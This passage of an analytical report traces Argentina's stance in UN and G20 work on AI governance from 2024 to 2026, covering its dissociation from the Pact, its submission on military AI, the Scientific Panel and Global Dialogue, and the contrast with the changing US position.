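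Later writers connected Milei's foreign policy with AI in other ways. Perceval (2025), in *Fortalecer el multilaterismo en un mundo en llamas*, accused Argentina of "serial dissociation" from international agreements and wrote that the transnational far right regards AI regulation as suffocating for markets. Blinder, López and Vera (2025), in *Imaginarios geopolíticos sobre la inteligencia artificial en las políticas exterior y doméstica*, studied what Milei and his circle said about AI during his first year in office and found a plan to make Argentina one of the world's four AI hubs by attracting technology companies with light regulation. Milei's adviser Demian Reidel argued that heavy regulation had killed innovation in Europe. Mayoraz and his co-signers may have had the same concern when they put AI regulation on their list.

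## What has Argentina done since in international work on AI?

Argentina has repeated its dissociation in later UN work on AI, and in August 2025 it cited the decision as a reason to stay outside the consensus on the two bodies that the Compact called for. But it also sent the UN its views on military AI and told the Assembly that international cooperation on AI was important. In February 2026 it did not join the United States in voting against the Scientific Panel's members. Its delegates have also raised objections, mainly about free speech online, that they did not raise in their speeches in September and October 2024.

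### Military AI

In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, on AI in the military domain and its effects on peace and security. Argentina sent the UN a submission about it in 2025 that is much more detailed than its brief statements on civilian AI. The government called AI a legitimate way to strengthen a country's defences, particularly in non-lethal uses such as logistics, intelligence processing, cyber defence and training. It also warned that AI might make states more willing to use force, leave people less time to decide, carry undetected biases, or spread autonomous systems to non-state groups.

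Argentina concluded that states needed common principles and "verifiable safeguards". It wanted any rules to guarantee meaningful human control, which means that people keep real authority over critical decisions such as the use of force. But it warned against "general or premature regulations" that could hold back legitimate defensive technology. These positions are compatible if rules separate lethal from non-lethal uses, as Argentina asked, and set strict conditions for weapons but few for software that plans supply routes. Some uses are harder to classify, such as intelligence processing, which Argentina listed among the uses it favoured. A program that sorts intelligence may help determine whom a weapon strikes, and the government did not explain how much human control such a program would need.

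It also drew attention to a working group on responsible military AI at the 2024 conference of the Americas' defence ministers in Mendoza, Argentina. The aim was to work towards international standards. That the government presented this as an achievement suggests it does not oppose every international rule on AI.

Only the last paragraph of the submission concerned the Pact, which resolution 79/239 cites in its preamble. Argentina stated that the citation implied no "commitment, endorsement, or support" from it. Later in 2025, Argentina voted for four draft resolutions in the disarmament committee while repeating its objection to wording on the Pact. In both cases, it was able to take part in the substantive work and address the Pact in a few sentences.

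### The resolution on the Panel and the Dialogue

The dissociation had a larger effect on 26 August 2025, when the UN General Assembly created the Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), opens by recalling the Pact and the Compact, and limits the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI. The Panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and write one report a year, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, and one of its purposes is to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals.

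The Assembly adopted the text without a vote after eight months of negotiations led by Costa Rica and Spain. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), Argentina's delegate then recognised the importance of progress in international cooperation on AI, but said the draft contained elements that "do not reflect the priorities or approaches" of Argentina in this field. The delegate said Argentina dissociated itself from the whole draft for this reason and because it had dissociated itself from the Pact "and its annexes".

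This is the clearest example of the 2024 decision affecting what Argentina does on AI. The delegate also gave a reason concerning AI itself, but did not say which elements were unwelcome. The Dialogue's link to the Sustainable Development Goals was probably one of them, since Argentina had repeatedly rejected the 2030 Agenda. The United States objected to that link too, and to the wording on gender, but it dissociated itself only from those references and joined the consensus on the rest. Argentina could have done the same, so it is hard to tell whether it disliked the two bodies themselves or rejected them because they came from the Pact.

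Russia, with which critics in Buenos Aires had grouped Argentina, welcomed the resolution and promised to take an active part in both bodies.

Argentina's statement is easy to miss. The UN press summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, omits it, and Spain's delegate later called the adoption by consensus a milestone. It was adopted by consensus in the UN's sense of the word. Argentina also helps pay for the two bodies. A Secretariat official put part of their cost at 60,000 to 100,000 dollars a year from 2026, excluding meetings.

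### The vote on the Panel's members

On 12 February 2026 the Assembly considered the Secretary-General's list of 40 experts, chosen from more than 2,700 applicants. The United States demanded a recorded vote and urged other delegations to vote no, but only Paraguay did. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) gives the result as 117 in favour and 2 against, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine explained that it supported the Panel but had serious reservations about the expert Russia had nominated.

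Argentina neither opposed the list nor abstained, so it either voted in favour or was one of the 72 members that cast no vote. It did not explain its position, since none of the ten speakers in the transcript, the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2026), was Argentine. A vote in favour would have been notable for a government that had refused to endorse the Panel's creation six months earlier. An absence would reveal much less, as in the vote on Russia's amendment in 2024. Either way, Argentina did not join the United States in opposing the Panel, even though the US delegate appealed to national sovereignty much as Milei had.

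Experts from Brazil, Chile and Mexico are on the Panel, according to *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), an article by the Canada-based research institute IISD. Apparently none are from Argentina. This is weak evidence of the government's attitude, because experts could apply through an open call and do not represent their countries.

The Panel's co-chairs, the journalist Maria Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described its work to the Assembly in June, at the *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*. Seven working groups had covered topics from the science of AI to jobs, security and human rights. Their preliminary report was due in Geneva in July, in time for the first Global Dialogue. Governments are free to ignore the report. But Ressa told delegates that "the window to act is open", so a government that opposes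 regulation has some reason to expect others to cite the Panel's findings in support of regulation.

It is unclear what part, if any, Argentina took in the Geneva meeting. The second Dialogue, planned for New York in 2027, may matter more to Argentina. The Dialogue's co-chairs are to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI. These understandings will inform a review of the Compact, at which the Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

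### The G20 declarations

In November 2024, two months after the Pact, Argentina refused to sign a declaration on AI by the heads of the G20 countries' parliaments. Every other G20 country signed it, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Argentina refuses to sign G20 statement on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The signatories called for AI regulation that is transparent, ethical and centred on human beings, and for measures to narrow the gap in AI between rich and poor countries.

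The newspaper's title links the refusal to AI more closely than the evidence supports. The declaration also dealt with poverty, the environment, gender equality and the reform of global governance. The article gives no reason for Argentina's refusal, and any of these subjects could have been the obstacle. In October, for example, Argentina had broken the G20's consensus on a ministerial declaration about women's empowerment. AI may have played a part, since Martín Menem, the president of the Chamber of Deputies, had co-signed the draft that listed AI regulation among the Pact's faults. But this was a meeting of parliamentary leaders, so the refusal does not directly show the position of Milei's government.

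Milei himself was more accommodating at the G20 leaders' summit later that month. He signed the final document, and his government then announced its dissociation from parts of the text, chiefly those on the 2030 Agenda, as the journalist Axel Olivares reported. In a speech at the summit, Milei said that "global governance" had come to mean impositions of every kind and left countries a choice between submission and rebellion. His partial signature was neither, since it let Argentina join the common text while rejecting the passages it disliked, as Türkiye and Hungary had done with the Pact.

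### Online speech and the information society

Argentina made its most specific objection to international digital policy also in November 2024, when it cast the only vote against a UN draft resolution on preventing digital violence against women and girls. The vote was 170 in favour with 13 abstentions, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Argentina votes against UN resolution on women and girls*. Its representative argued that "hate speech", "misinformation" and "disinformation" were ambiguous terms that governments could abuse to restrict freedom of expression.

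The argument has some force, because a government that may decide what counts as disinformation can use that power against its critics, and a vague definition makes this easier. The objection would also apply to the Compact's passage on hate speech, but Argentina had not raised it there, so the later vote cannot establish the reason for the earlier decision. The vote was also not unusual for Argentina at the time. A few days before, it had cast the only vote against a draft on the rights of indigenous peoples.

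Argentina restated its position on 17 December 2025, when the General Assembly reviewed 20 years of work since the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process on the internet and development. The Assembly adopted without a vote an outcome document that includes a fellowship to train government officials in AI and makes the Internet Governance Forum, an annual discussion meeting, a permanent UN body. In the transcript (United Nations, *General Assembly*, 2025), Argentina's delegate thanked the negotiators but distanced the country from references to the 2030 Agenda, the Pact and the Compact, this time naming the Compact separately. The delegate also rejected the wording on gender, misinformation, disinformation and hate speech, which Argentina considered outside the summit's mandate.

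The statement ended with a different argument, that Argentina did not agree with governance that limited sovereignty and governments' ability to organise their productive forces as they saw fit. This argument is in tension with the defence of free speech, because it also protects governments that censor the internet or regulate AI heavily. Saudi Arabia and Iran both appealed to sovereignty in the same debate, and Iran also dissociated itself from the section on human rights. The same tension was present in Milei's case against the Pact, which had combined individual liberty with national sovereignty.

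Argentina did not mention the AI fellowship or the Scientific Panel in December. The United States criticised both by name.

By November 2026 Argentina was no longer alone in its position on digital violence. It abstained when 175 states supported a UN resolution on violence against women and girls, including online violence. Rosario3's *El Gobierno argentino se abstuvo en la votación de una resolución* (2026) reported that the abstention aligned Argentina with the United States and made it one of six countries that did not back the text. The 2024 resolution was different, so Argentina's move from voting against to abstaining does not necessarily mean that it had softened its view.

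### The change in the American position

The United States changed its position more than Argentina did over the same period. On 7 October 2024, its delegate said it was "proud to have supported" the Compact and firmly committed to the Sustainable Development Goals, according to the United Nations' official record, *General Assembly Seventy-ninth session 18th plenary meeting* (2024). It had reservations about duplicated work on AI and about a new UN office, but looked forward to helping carry out the Pact.

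Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. That August, the American delegate told the Assembly that the 2030 Agenda promoted "soft global governance" that conflicted with US sovereignty, and that the country would no longer routinely reaffirm the goals. The United States still accepted the Panel as a non-binding scientific process. It was less satisfied with the Dialogue, where it saw no need for governments to negotiate common understandings. In December it opposed any reference to the Compact or the Panel in the information society text, but did not call for a vote.

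In February 2026 the United States did, and its delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". He or she said the Pact and the Compact had "erroneously mandated" the Panel and would propose UN regulation of AI, which the United States had consistently opposed. The United States had opposed a stronger UN role in AI before, as the reservation about a UN office shows. But it had supported both texts in 2024, and the Panel has no power to regulate. It also made a more practical complaint, that the Secretariat had chosen the experts behind closed doors, too quickly and without properly consulting governments. Mexico, by contrast, praised the selection as diligent.

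The new American arguments resemble those Milei made in September 2024, especially on sovereignty and the 2030 Agenda, but this does not mean that Argentina caused the change in the American position. A new administration took office between the two American positions, and its delegates did not cite Argentina in any of these three debates. The two governments also took different positions. In August 2025 Argentina rejected the entire resolution on the Panel and the Dialogue, while the United States joined the consensus. Six months later the United States voted against the Panel's members, and Argentina did not.
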